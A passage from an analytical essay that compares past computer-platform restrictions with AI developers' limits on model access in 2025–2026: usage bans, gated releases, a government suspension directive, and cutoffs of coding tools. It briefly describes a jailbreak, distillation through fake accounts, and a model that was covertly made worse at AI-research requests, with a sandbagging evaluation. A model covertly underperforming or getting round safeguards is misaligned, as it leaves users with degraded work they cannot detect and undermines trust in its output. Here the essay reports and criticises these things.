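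Intel's restriction hurt AMD, which copied the platform, much more than it hurt the computer makers that built on it. In *Examining the silicon dies of the Intel 386 processor* (2023), the engineer Ken Shirriff credits the 386 with ending IBM's control of the PC market and making Compaq the leader in PC design. Compaq lost a backup chip supplier but gained a chance to pass IBM, so it had little reason to leave Intel's platform.

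### Unity charges for games already on sale

Unity restricted its builders more broadly and had to back down. The company sells a game engine, the software many studios use to make and run their games. In September 2023 it announced a fee of up to 20 cents for each new installation of any game that had passed set thresholds for revenue and installations. The fee would start in January 2024 and apply even to games that studios had released under the old terms.

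Rebuilding a finished game with another engine was expensive, but a studio could choose Unreal Engine or Godot, a free open-source engine, for its next game. Studios could also put pressure on Unity without leaving. A group of them, mostly mobile game makers, turned off Unity's advertising service in their existing games, which immediately reduced Unity's income and required no new code.

Within two weeks Unity limited the fee to games made with future versions of the engine and capped it at 2.5% of a game's revenue. Its chief executive left in October, and a year after the announcement his successor canceled the fee for games. The restriction failed, but Unity kept its platform and still had many customers.

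Unity's fee on released games resembled IBM's back royalties. Both companies asked for money from builders that had already invested, which gave those builders a reason to expect more such demands. The 2.5% cap alone was not enough, because studios also had to believe that Unity would not change the terms again.

### The five conditions

These four companies differ in size, industry and period, and their results were known before anyone compared them, so a theory fitted to them needs testing on other cases. But they show that tightening control doesn't always fail, and they suggest five conditions that affect whether builders stay.

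| Condition | IBM, 1987 | Intel, 1986 | Apple, 1997 | Unity, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership of the scarce part | Weak; Microsoft and Intel owned the main parts | Strong | Strong | Strong for finished games, weaker for new ones |
| Compatibility with the installed base | Programs worked, cards did not | Old programs worked | Old programs worked | Existing games worked |
| Distance of substitutes | Close | Far until 1991 | Far for existing users | Close for new games |
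| Builders' ability to act together | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Trust that rules will not change | Damaged | Damaged by shortages | Lost among clone makers | Badly damaged |
| Result | Lost control | Kept its position | Kept its position | Withdrew the fee |

*Ownership of the scarce part* means that builders need something only the owner can supply. A patent is not enough, because IBM had patents on Micro Channel and customers could do without it. Evidence for this condition would be builders continuing to buy the part after its price rises or its terms get worse, while dropping the owner's other products. Builders leaving an owner that clearly had such a part would be evidence against it. An observer has to name the part before the owner tightens control, because people easily pick the wrong one, as Teece's example of computer retailers shows.

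An owner that breaks *compatibility with the installed base* makes its builders pay to switch, and they may as well spend that money on moving to a rival. The PS/2 supports this, since clone makers adopted its compatible graphics and mostly ignored its incompatible bus. If builders regularly adopted incompatible versions as quickly as compatible ones, compatibility would matter less than it seems to. Compatibility cannot protect an owner by itself, since studios rebelled against Unity even though their existing games kept working.

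The *distance of substitutes* is how much worse off a builder would be with the next best option, counting both lower earnings and the cost of the move. A strong test is a case where a new substitute arrives while the owner's terms stay the same. AMD's 386 came close to this, and its quick sales support the condition. If builders had a cheap, nearly equal alternative and still accepted much harsher terms, that would be evidence against it. This condition overlaps with ownership of the scarce part but is not the same, because an owner may be the only legal source of a part that a different product can replace.

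*Builders' ability to act together* matters most when a substitute becomes useful only after many companies adopt it. If this factor is important, we would expect builders to stay until they reach a public agreement and then leave as a group. If they leave one at a time without an agreement, difficulty coordinating was not what kept them on the platform. The evidence from the PC is mixed. EISA was a clear example of such an agreement, but most clone makers resisted IBM simply by continuing to sell ISA computers. Unity's customers needed less coordination, because each studio that turned off Unity's ads hurt Unity whether or not the others followed.

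All four companies damaged *trust that rules will not change*, including the two that succeeded, so an owner can evidently survive some loss of trust. Apple and Intel mostly hurt companies that copied their products, and other builders could carry on much as before. IBM and Unity made demands on a large share of the companies they depended on, including some demands that applied to products already sold. The best evidence of whether lost trust drives builders away would come from a change that made the rules less predictable without raising anyone's current costs. If new builders then stopped joining and existing ones invested less, lost trust would be the likely reason. If builders kept joining and investing as usual, they were probably considering only the current price and the lack of alternatives.

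## What do AI developers restrict, and for what reasons?

IBM restricted the PS/2 to protect its own business. AI developers restrict their models partly for the same reason, but they also want to keep dangerous abilities away from attackers. A restriction meant to protect sales has failed if it drives too many builders away, but one that prevents attacks may still be worth having. IBM also chose its own restrictions, whereas in June 2026 the US government helped decide who could use the newest models from two AI companies.

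### Limits on weights, outputs and users

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have the best-known restrictions. Neither lets customers download the weights of its leading models, so builders have to use an API, which makes the other restrictions much easier to enforce. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to slow, suspend or end the access of anyone it suspects of breaking its rules, including people who use Claude only through a builder's product.

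Huxiu's *AI大厂，正在互相设防* ("AI giants are guarding against each other," 2026) reports that both companies forbid customers to use a model's answers to develop a competing model. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms of service, says Anthropic's ban is broader and covers training any other AI model without permission. On that reading, a company that wanted to fine-tune a small model on Claude's answers to customer complaints would need Anthropic's permission, even if it never sold the model.

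Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, including Russia and China. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that OpenAI's products were also unavailable in China. In 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies controlled by owners in those countries, wherever the companies operate. A software company in Singapore with a 60% Chinese owner cannot use Claude, even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore. Someone who works in Paris for a company registered in Moscow cannot use it either.

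In November 2026 Russian media reported this as a new ban that would start on the 12th. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a 'new' Claude AI ban* (2026) compared Anthropic's lists of supported countries from May and November and found them identical. A new version of the usage policy did take effect on November 12, but Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says most of the changes clarify existing rules.

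Anthropic also checks some users' identities. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some people said Anthropic closed their accounts after they showed a Chinese passport, while others said they could still use Claude. Meduza had reported similar complaints from people with Russian passports in October. Meduza summarizes the rules as depending on where people are and who they work for, not on citizenship. Under these rules, a Chinese citizen who lives in Paris and works for a French company should qualify, but it is unclear how much weight Anthropic gives to a passport.

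AI developers release some models only to approved users. The best-known case, described in IBM's statement *Open Source, After Mythos* (Thomas, 2026), is Claude Mythos. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and said it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities at a level few human experts could match. It offered a limited preview through Project Glasswing so that people who defend software and networks could use the model first. OpenAI has a program for security researchers called Trusted Access for Cyber. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defense think tank RUSI, says some researchers find it unclear what kind of access such programs give them.

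Gated access has a precedent in GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019. OpenAI said it wanted to give people time to assess the model and discuss its effects. RUSI sees the release of Mythos as a continuation of that practice.

Developers can also hold a model back from everyone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced several delays at Anthropic, where he is chief executive, which news reports sometimes confused. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse *classifiers*, programs that detect dangerous requests and answers. It limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring, as Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*,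 reported. Only the pause in general release keeps a finished model from builders, though the training delay means they will get a future model later.

### The restrictions of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that created a process for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (Associated Press) that the order described participation as voluntary and that officials had not finished developing the process. RUSI adds that a classified threshold would determine which models the order covered. Developers therefore could not work out for themselves which releases the government might delay. Also on June 2, Anthropic said it was giving more organizations access to Mythos.

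A week later Anthropic released two models. Anyone could use Fable 5, while only Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic presented Fable as a safer version of Mythos.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to both models for foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to turn off the models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its regional rules did not depend on citizenship, so it probably had no reliable way to separate American users from everyone else. The law firm Greenberg Traurig later told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users'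 nationality.

The directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. According to Anthropic, the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

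Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but at least one outside expert agreed. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that he had reviewed an analysis of the research on Fable and found no risk beyond those posed by other publicly available models.

OpenAI previewed its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on June 26. At the government's request, it offered the model only to a small group of partners, about 20 according to O'Brien, and gave the government their names. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including network defenders. OpenAI said it agreed because it thought a limited preview was the best way to release the model broadly within weeks.

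Hours later, Anthropic announced that the government would let it supply Mythos 5 to a small group of network defenders and infrastructure companies, while Fable 5 was still offline. The government had thus restored the more powerful model before the one with stronger safeguards. This order is understandable, because it is easier to vet a few organizations than to rely on safeguards against millions of strangers.

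OpenAI got its broad release on July 9, 13 days after the preview. Quartz (2026) reported that the Trump administration had approved it.

Anthropic chose to limit Mythos to approved users, OpenAI agreed to a request, and on June 12 Anthropic obeyed an order. These differences matter in judging the companies' motives, but they matter less to a builder that has lost access. The immediate damage was probably small, because builders had had only three days to start relying on Fable 5 and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The bigger effect may be on the risk of a cutoff (*h* in the builder's rule), which now depends on officials as well as the developer. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access to the newest AI model."

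### Five reasons for restricting a model

A useful way to separate the reasons for a restriction is to ask what would make it unnecessary.

| Reason | Clearest example | What would make the restriction unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Mythos for approved defenders only | Better safeguards, or repairs to the software at risk |
| Protection from copying | Ban on building rival models with outputs | A model that rivals no longer want to copy |
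| Scarce computing capacity | Google's limit on Meta's use of Gemini | More computers |
| Government order | Fable 5 going offline on June 12 | A decision by officials |
| Commercial advantage | Part of Anthropic's rule on Chinese-owned companies | Loss of the advantage |

There is fairly strong evidence that developers worry about misuse. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to refuse prohibited requests for help with cyberattacks. Classifiers also scan each answer for dangerous material on hacking or biology as the model writes it. If they detect any in a high-risk case, the system can pause while a larger model reviews the conversation, and it withholds the answer if that model finds it unacceptable. OpenAI may then check the user's other conversations for a pattern. The company also used more than 700,000 hours of computing time, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for *universal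 jailbreaks*, which work across many kinds of request.

These safeguards also make the product worse for honest customers. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might block or slow legitimate work, and Anthropic said many users had complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad. A company that cared only about this year's sales would have little reason to refuse paying customers' requests, except perhaps to avoid lawsuits or regulation. There is also evidence that the danger is real. Anthropic reported, in an account RUSI cites, that a group backed by the Chinese state used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets.

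The bans on using outputs are meant to prevent copying. Huxiu, citing Reuters, says Anthropic told US senators in June that people linked to Alibaba had tried to copy Claude's abilities through distillation. They allegedly used almost 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. If so, each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy customer might make. That would help explain why Anthropic wants to know who its users are as well as what they ask.

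Huxiu also reports that Meta limited its employees' use of Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, in building its own AI models. Meta worried that rivals' outputs could get into its training data and cause legal trouble. So the bans affect companies that try to follow them, even if they do little to stop someone with thousands of fake accounts.

Developers sometimes restrict access because they have too few computers. Around March 2026, Google told Meta that it could not supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy, and Huxiu says the shortage delayed some of Meta's internal AI projects. Google's other customers had the same problem to a lesser degree, which makes it less likely that Google limited Meta because the two compete. OpenAI also cited limited capacity when it said it would at first offer a very fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol only to selected customers.

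A government order is the easiest reason to identify, but officials can have mixed motives too. By June the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a national security risk, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic had sued. RUSI thinks the government singled out Anthropic partly to demonstrate its power over AI companies. Stamos said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the directive had a factual basis. But the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the decision was about security.

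Commercial advantage is harder to isolate because it usually accompanies another reason. RUSI argues that giving the government early access can help a developer win contracts and keep competitors out, and that being a trusted partner may be valuable in itself. Amodei says Anthropic's safety practices help it recruit and also attract some customers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after it announced the training delay. One day's share price is weak evidence, but if caution attracts employees and investors, a delay hurts a developer's business less than it seems to.

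Anthropic has made some sacrifices, though. Nolan reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, having already moved dozens.

Anthropic's 2025 rule on foreign ownership combines security and competitive reasons. The company warned that businesses controlled by hostile governments could use Claude to develop products for military and intelligence services, and that they could use distillation to improve their own AI and compete with companies based in the United States and allied countries. The rule covers a Chinese-owned maker of children's games as well as a Chinese-owned drone company. A rule against military use alone could have been narrower, but Anthropic would have had to find out what each company was doing, which is much harder than checking who owns it.

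### How does this compare with what IBM did?

IBM's three main measures were a new bus, a design that was hard to copy, and a demand for back royalties. Each has a counterpart in AI, but the similarity is close only for the efforts to prevent copying.

Micro Channel made customers replace equipment that still worked. None of the AI restrictions does quite that, but the closest is a condition Anthropic attached to Fable 5. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, a change it admits "carries real costs for us with customers." Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 the day after the model's release, while its lawyers considered what the rule meant for customer data and internal code. Microsoft may have had another reason too, because it had been moving its developers from Anthropic's coding tool to its own.

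A builder that has promised clients that no outside company will store their data faces a similar problem. It might be able to switch to Fable with hardly any new code, but it would have to break or renegotiate that promise. As with the faster PS/2s, only customers who wanted the better model had to accept the new condition.

The restrictions on weights and outputs correspond to IBM's efforts to stop clones. IBM relied on copyright and patents, whereas AI developers rely on secrecy for the weights and terms of use for the outputs. A patent applies even to companies that have never dealt with its owner, but terms of use generally bind only the people who accept them, so a developer needs to know who is using its models. That may be one reason OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), began requiring approval in November for services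 that pass users through to its models.

IBM could also more easily tell companies that made add-ons for the PS/2 from companies that copied it, since nobody could turn a modem card into a PS/2. But a company that builds a product on Claude normally collects thousands of Claude's answers, and those answers are the data it would need to train a competing model. AI developers therefore have to restrict what customers do with answers they have already bought.

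No developer has demanded payment for past use along with any of these restrictions. Developers normally charge for API access as customers use it, so they would have little to collect. IBM could demand back royalties only because clone makers had used its patents for years without paying. The closest legal parallel would be a developer suing a company that had already trained a model on its outputs and asking for a share of the sales.

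For ordinary builders, the nearest counterpart to IBM's demand for back royalties is a change of terms after they have invested. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's ownership rule took effect immediately. A company that had spent a year building on Claude could lose access because of who owned its shares, without having broken any earlier rule. This is worse for the company than a back royalty because, although it owes nothing, it has to rebuild its product. Mitac could keep selling computers once it had settled with IBM. However, Anthropic's rule affects far fewer companies than IBM's demand did, so most other builders had less reason to see it as a threat.

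IBM wanted as many people as possible to buy the PS/2, provided they bought it from IBM. It had nothing like Glasswing, under which Anthropic withheld Mythos from people who would have paid for it.

### Can a restriction succeed if customers leave?

If gated access is meant to prevent attacks, it should be judged by how well it does that, not by how many customers the developer loses. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders with access to it can fix 200 a month. Giving defenders a three-month head start would leave attackers 400 flaws to exploit, rather than the 1,000 they would have if the developer released the model to everyone at once. The developer could achieve its purpose even if it lost a third of its customers to competitors in those three months.

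The benefit depends on how soon attackers can get something just as good elsewhere. If *N* is the number of flaws, *f* the number that defenders fix each month, *T* the length of the restriction in months and *L* the time until an equally capable unguarded model appears, then the number left for attackers is

N − f × min(T, L)

If an unguarded rival model appears after one month, 800 flaws are left instead of 400. Keeping the restriction for another two months would then lose the developer customers and protect nobody. But if the rival is weaker and can find only a quarter of the flaws, attackers can use it to find 200 of the 800, and the restriction still keeps them from finding the other 600.

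Amodei has given a rough idea of how long *L* might be. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The lead over Chinese models is probably the more important limit, because many of those models are open-weight and American rivals may have safeguards of their own. RUSI is skeptical of the usual estimates of that lead. It says some open models are closing in on the best models in tests of hacking ability, though closed models were still better at the most difficult part, working out how to exploit a flaw.

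A six-week delay in training uses up between 12% and 23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months, and almost half of a three-month lead over an American competitor. The developer uses that time to improve its own security. Under Glasswing, the developer instead uses its lead to give defenders time, without slowing development.

The main reply to this argument is that restrictions push people toward models with no safeguards. RUSI makes a similar argument about countries. Foreign users, including American allies, learned from the June directive that they could lose a leading model overnight, and RUSI expects this to encourage governments to build their own models or adopt open-weight ones, including Chinese ones. Developers also can't monitor people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

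How much protection is lost depends on which users switch to another model. If a law firm switches to an open-weight model because it dislikes Anthropic's data rules, the risk of a cyberattack hardly changes, although Anthropic loses money that could have paid for safety work. If an attacker switches, the restriction helps only to the extent that the other model is worse. Attackers have the strongest reason to look for an alternative, so a restriction may fail to stop them even if the developer keeps most of its customers.

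When the government took Fable offline, Anthropic argued that it made no sense to recall a model over abilities that other public models already had. Its decision to restrict Mythos is consistent with that argument, because Anthropic believed few experts and no widely available model could match what Mythos did. But by the same argument, the case for restricting Mythos gets weaker as other models improve.

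A restriction can also exclude too many defenders. Glasswing's partners got Mythos early, while a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains popular free software may have had to wait. In the example, if so few defenders have access that they can fix only 100 flaws a month, 700 flaws remain after a three-month head start, instead of 400. So OpenAI had a reasonable point when it said that limiting access to GPT-5.6 Sol kept the model from people who protect networks.

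### IBM's argument for openness

IBM, which once tried to take back control of the PC, now argues against concentrating control of AI. Rob Thomas, who runs its software business, published *Open Source, After Mythos* two months before the June restrictions. Thomas accepts that the instinct to restrict a powerful model is understandable and that openness does not remove risk. But he thinks no single company can foresee every way a technology might fail or be abused once other systems depend on it. He therefore thinks more people should be able to inspect and improve the technology, as they do with open-source software.

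Amodei argues that a developer's safeguards determine whether someone can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and that developers must be willing to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer hold the model back, and anyone with enough skill can try to train the safeguards away.

Thomas's comparison with open-source software works better for some risks than for others. When volunteers find a flaw in an open-source program, its maintainers can publish a repair, and users are safer once they install it. Outside researchers could find faults in an open-weight model in the same way. But if the danger is that people will use the model to attack other people's software, publishing a safer version does not help, because an attacker can keep the old one. Weights are also far harder to interpret than source code, since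 they are billions of numbers with no explanation attached.

Developers could allow more scrutiny without publishing the weights. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR, "employee-like access" to its models. Such access partly answers Thomas's objection that too few people understand these systems, though Anthropic still chooses the evaluators. RUSI notes that developers and regulators have not agreed on how much access an evaluator needs.

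IBM has commercial reasons for its position, as Anthropic does for its own. Thomas predicts that open models will shift profits from companies that own the basic technology to those that know how to apply it, and IBM sells software and services that help companies apply it. The PC is a poor precedent for this prediction, because much of the profit went to Microsoft and Intel rather than to the companies that built and sold the machines.

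## What happened when AI developers restricted their builders?

Between June 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each moved to cut off a company that made coding tools, and Anthropic secretly weakened its best public model for some kinds of AI research. Both toolmakers ended up with access to the models they had been about to lose. Anthropic kept its limits on research but stopped hiding them.

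### Windsurf loses direct access to Claude

Windsurf made a coding tool that let users choose among several companies' models. On June 3, 2025, its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had sharply cut Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Windsurf says Anthropic is limiting its direct access to Claude AI models* reports that Mohan complained of short notice and said Windsurf had wanted to pay for full capacity. Particle.news' *Anthropic Cuts Windsurf's Claude Access Following OpenAI Acquisition Reports* puts the notice at less than five days.

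Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude because of news reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for $3 billion. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" (Zeff, 2025, *Anthropic co-founder on cutting access to Windsurf*). But van Klinken (2025), in *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic*, pointed out that Windsurf was still independent as far as outsiders knew.

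Kaplan also cited a shortage of computing capacity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Capacity was probably the smaller reason, because a general shortage would have affected Windsurf's rivals too. American Bazaar reported that Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have direct access to the new Claude 4 models from launch day, while Windsurf did not.

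Windsurf stopped offering the older Claude models to people on its free plan or a trial, and looked for other companies that could run Claude for its paying customers. It also let users "bring their own key," which meant opening an account with Anthropic, copying a code from it into Windsurf and paying Anthropic directly for their use of Claude. So Anthropic was still willing to sell Claude to Windsurf's users, though not to Windsurf itself. Those users now had two bills, since Windsurf's price no longer covered their use of Claude. Windsurf meanwhile promoted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a reduced rate.

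OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf collapsed in July 2025. Google hired Mohan, and Cognition, which makes Devin, bought the rest of the company. Cognition was already an Anthropic customer, and Windsurf's users got Claude back. Windsurf had lost a supplier for several weeks because of an expected sale to OpenAI that never happened.

In August 2025 Anthropic also cut off OpenAI itself. *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an article generated by ChatGPT, says Anthropic accused OpenAI of using Anthropic's coding tools in a way that broke the ban on building competing products. This dispute was simpler than the one with Windsurf, because OpenAI was clearly a competitor and Anthropic was objecting to something OpenAI had done, not to who might own the company later, as it had with Windsurf.

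### Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it published a 319-page *system card*, which describes the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. In one paragraph, Anthropic wrote that Fable would be less useful for requests "targeting frontier LLM development," meaning work on the most advanced language models. Examples included designing AI chips and building the systems that train a model across many computers.

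Fable's other safeguards were visible. If a classifier detected a request about hacking, dangerous biology or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. For requests about frontier AI research, Fable itself would answer, but less well, and the user would not know. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's list of possible methods: altering the user's request, pushing the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, or fine-tuning a small part of the model to be worse at the task.

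Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up AI development, especially about helping companies build equally dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. But companies could ignore the terms, so Anthropic wanted to enforce the rule through the model itself.

Anthropic's reason for hiding the limits was more practical. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic wanted to release Fable quickly, and a visible safeguard takes longer to build because it has to withstand users who test it repeatedly to find a way around it. A hidden safeguard can also be narrower, so it blocks fewer legitimate requests.

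### Who did the limits affect?

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Those few organizations could have a much larger share of their own requests affected. If 10,000 organizations sent a million requests, for example, the limits would weaken the answers to 300 requests, all from fewer than ten organizations, or more than 30 each. The average organization would send only 100 requests, so an affected organization of that size would get weakened answers to about a third of them. An AI company probably sends far more requests than average, which would make the share smaller.

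The visible safeguards affected many more people than the hidden limits did. Anthropic's early data showed that over 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch to Opus, so up to 5% may have. Users complained about those switches too, but the hidden limits caused much more anger. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included safety experts who usually agreed with Anthropic.

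Hidden limits harm even users whose requests are not restricted. Suppose a researcher asks Fable to improve a training program and the new version performs badly. The idea may be poor, Fable may have made an ordinary mistake, or Anthropic may have weakened the answer. The researcher can't tell which, and neither can a colleague whose work is only loosely related to language models and whose requests Fable answers normally, so both have to check more of Fable's output. The clone makers of 1988 had a similar problem with IBM's pending patents, because they couldn't find out which rules applied to them until they had done the work.

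Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open-weight models, wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without notice is "categorically misaligned." Lambert also asked why Anthropic had not simply used a classifier, as it had for hacking and biology. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy made it much easier to argue that AI companies exaggerate dangers to justify a monopoly.

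Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while making it worse for others. He proposed the opposite rule, under which the company with the top model may not use it to develop frontier AI but everyone else may. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he said (Fortune, 2026). That is true only until a rival uses the top model to build a better one. Still, if Anthropic is worried about the overall pace of AI development, exempting itself is inconsistent, because its own research adds to that pace as much as anyone's.

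### What changed after two days?

On June 10, the day after the release, Anthropic apologized and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff." Starting that week, Opus 4.8 would visibly answer flagged requests about frontier AI development, and software using the API would get a reason for the refusal. Anthropic warned that users might see more mistaken refusals while it improved the classifiers.

The limits themselves stayed. Constantin's *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (2026) describes them as meant for China's AI companies, although the loudest complaints came from Western researchers. A November 2026 news item still described the hidden version of the limits as current, but a changelog dated June 11 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that it was replaced.

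Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Lambert praised the quick correction but said it did not fully repair the trust Anthropic had broken.

Andrew Ng, whose former team at Google published the Transformer design that language models now use, criticized the remaining restrictions. He accepted limits on hacking and biological weapons but thought Anthropic, which had benefited from other people's published research, was using safety to hold back potential competitors. He asked readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding people to write competing software with its tools, or Google refusing searches that would help build a search engine.

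The comparison with Microsoft captures builders' concerns but leaves out Anthropic's main argument. A competing spreadsheet does not endanger anyone outside the software business, whereas Anthropic thinks a powerful model without safeguards could. For the comparison to work, Ng has to show that the danger is small or that the limits do little to reduce it. He called the safety argument unconvincing. He also said that sudden changes by Anthropic had made builders, who want a stable platform, doubt whether they could rely on any single company's private model. That concern does not depend on who is right about safety.

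It is hard to tell how many researchers acted on those doubts. The government directive took Fable offline on June 12, two days after Anthropic's apology, so there was little time to see whether researchers would accept the visible limits.

A limit is also harder to make visible if the developer trains it into the model. Hetzscholdt's article says Anthropic deliberately held back improvement in some skills useful for frontier AI research, such as designing better language models, when it trained Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. According to the article, Anthropic disclosed this. But users would have no stronger version of an answer to compare with, and there would be no specific moment at which to show them a notice. The article also reports that the evaluator METR looked for deliberate underperformance in November and found no meaningful cases, though the model frequently refused a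 few AI research tasks. METR acknowledged that its methods could miss a subtle case.

### OpenAI gives notice to Cursor

Cursor was a larger coding tool than Windsurf. In June 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy its maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion in stock, and the purchase closed on August 14. SpaceX had absorbed xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February. Cursor, which Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Collab Following SpaceX Acquisition* describes as one of the largest buyers of other companies' models, now belonged to a competitor of the companies that sold them.

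On August 28 OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end its contract to supply Cursor, and proposed to shut off access 76 days later, on November 12. Until then Cursor could keep the models it had but would not get new ones, including OpenAI's next model, Astra. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that this was the longest notice the contract provided for.

OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms. As evidence, it said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The article OpenAI linked to describes xAI's violation as distillation. The contract gave OpenAI only a limited time after a change of ownership to decide whether to cancel.

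OpenAI also had a commercial interest in weakening Cursor. Asplund notes in *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code compete directly with Cursor. But Codex was already competing with Cursor before SpaceX bought it, and OpenAI kept supplying Cursor during that time. The change of owner therefore explains the timing better than competition between coding tools does, although competition with xAI may also have mattered.

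### Why Cursor could afford to wait

The people most at risk were developers who used OpenAI's models in Cursor. Cursor said those models handled about 5% of its traffic. If a cutoff had sent half of that traffic to other tools and the rest to other models within Cursor, Cursor would have lost about 2.5% of its traffic. It could have lost a larger share of its revenue if the developers who preferred OpenAI's models also paid the most.

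Cursor had alternatives. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor and SpaceX's AI business had jointly released Grok 4.5 in July, and that the model was available on every Cursor plan. Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said his company planned to add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. Developers could also have used their own OpenAI keys and paid standard prices.

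Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that Musk, the new owner, wrote, "I couldn't care less." But Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who had become a SpaceX executive, said the company was talking to OpenAI to resolve the problem, and that Cursor had for years treated OpenAI's platform as neutral infrastructure. The platform was never neutral, though, because OpenAI could cancel the contract after a change of ownership.

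European law would not have helped Cursor much. Constantin points out that the European Union's rules on switching between cloud services protect customers who want to leave a supplier, but not customers whose supplier wants to drop them.

### Did Cursor ever lose service?

When the November 12 deadline arrived, OpenAI extended it. On December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that existing models stayed available throughout.

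Cursor's users did have to wait for newer models. OpenAI had said in August that it would withhold them, and Cursor got the full GPT-6 family, including Astra, with the December agreement. The delay may have hurt Cursor more than the threatened cutoff, because programmers who want the newest model can often get it in a competing tool on the day it is released.

The agreement also strengthens protections on how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs. OpenAI said technical progress by both teams had made this possible, but did not describe that progress. These terms fit OpenAI's stated worry about distillation. OpenAI would have had little reason to come back with its best models if it had mainly wanted to remove a competitor's product from the market. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) adds that the deal will give more developers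 and businesses access to Astra, so OpenAI probably also wanted the sales.

Anthropic's part in the dispute is harder to reconcile with its 2025 statements. Kaplan had found it odd to sell Claude to a competitor, yet Anthropic offered more capacity to a tool whose owner developed Grok. Anthropic had sensible commercial reasons to treat this case differently, since it already had a partnership with SpaceX and Cursor's users gave it a chance to win business from OpenAI. But a builder could not have predicted from the Windsurf case whether it would lose access to Claude after a takeover.

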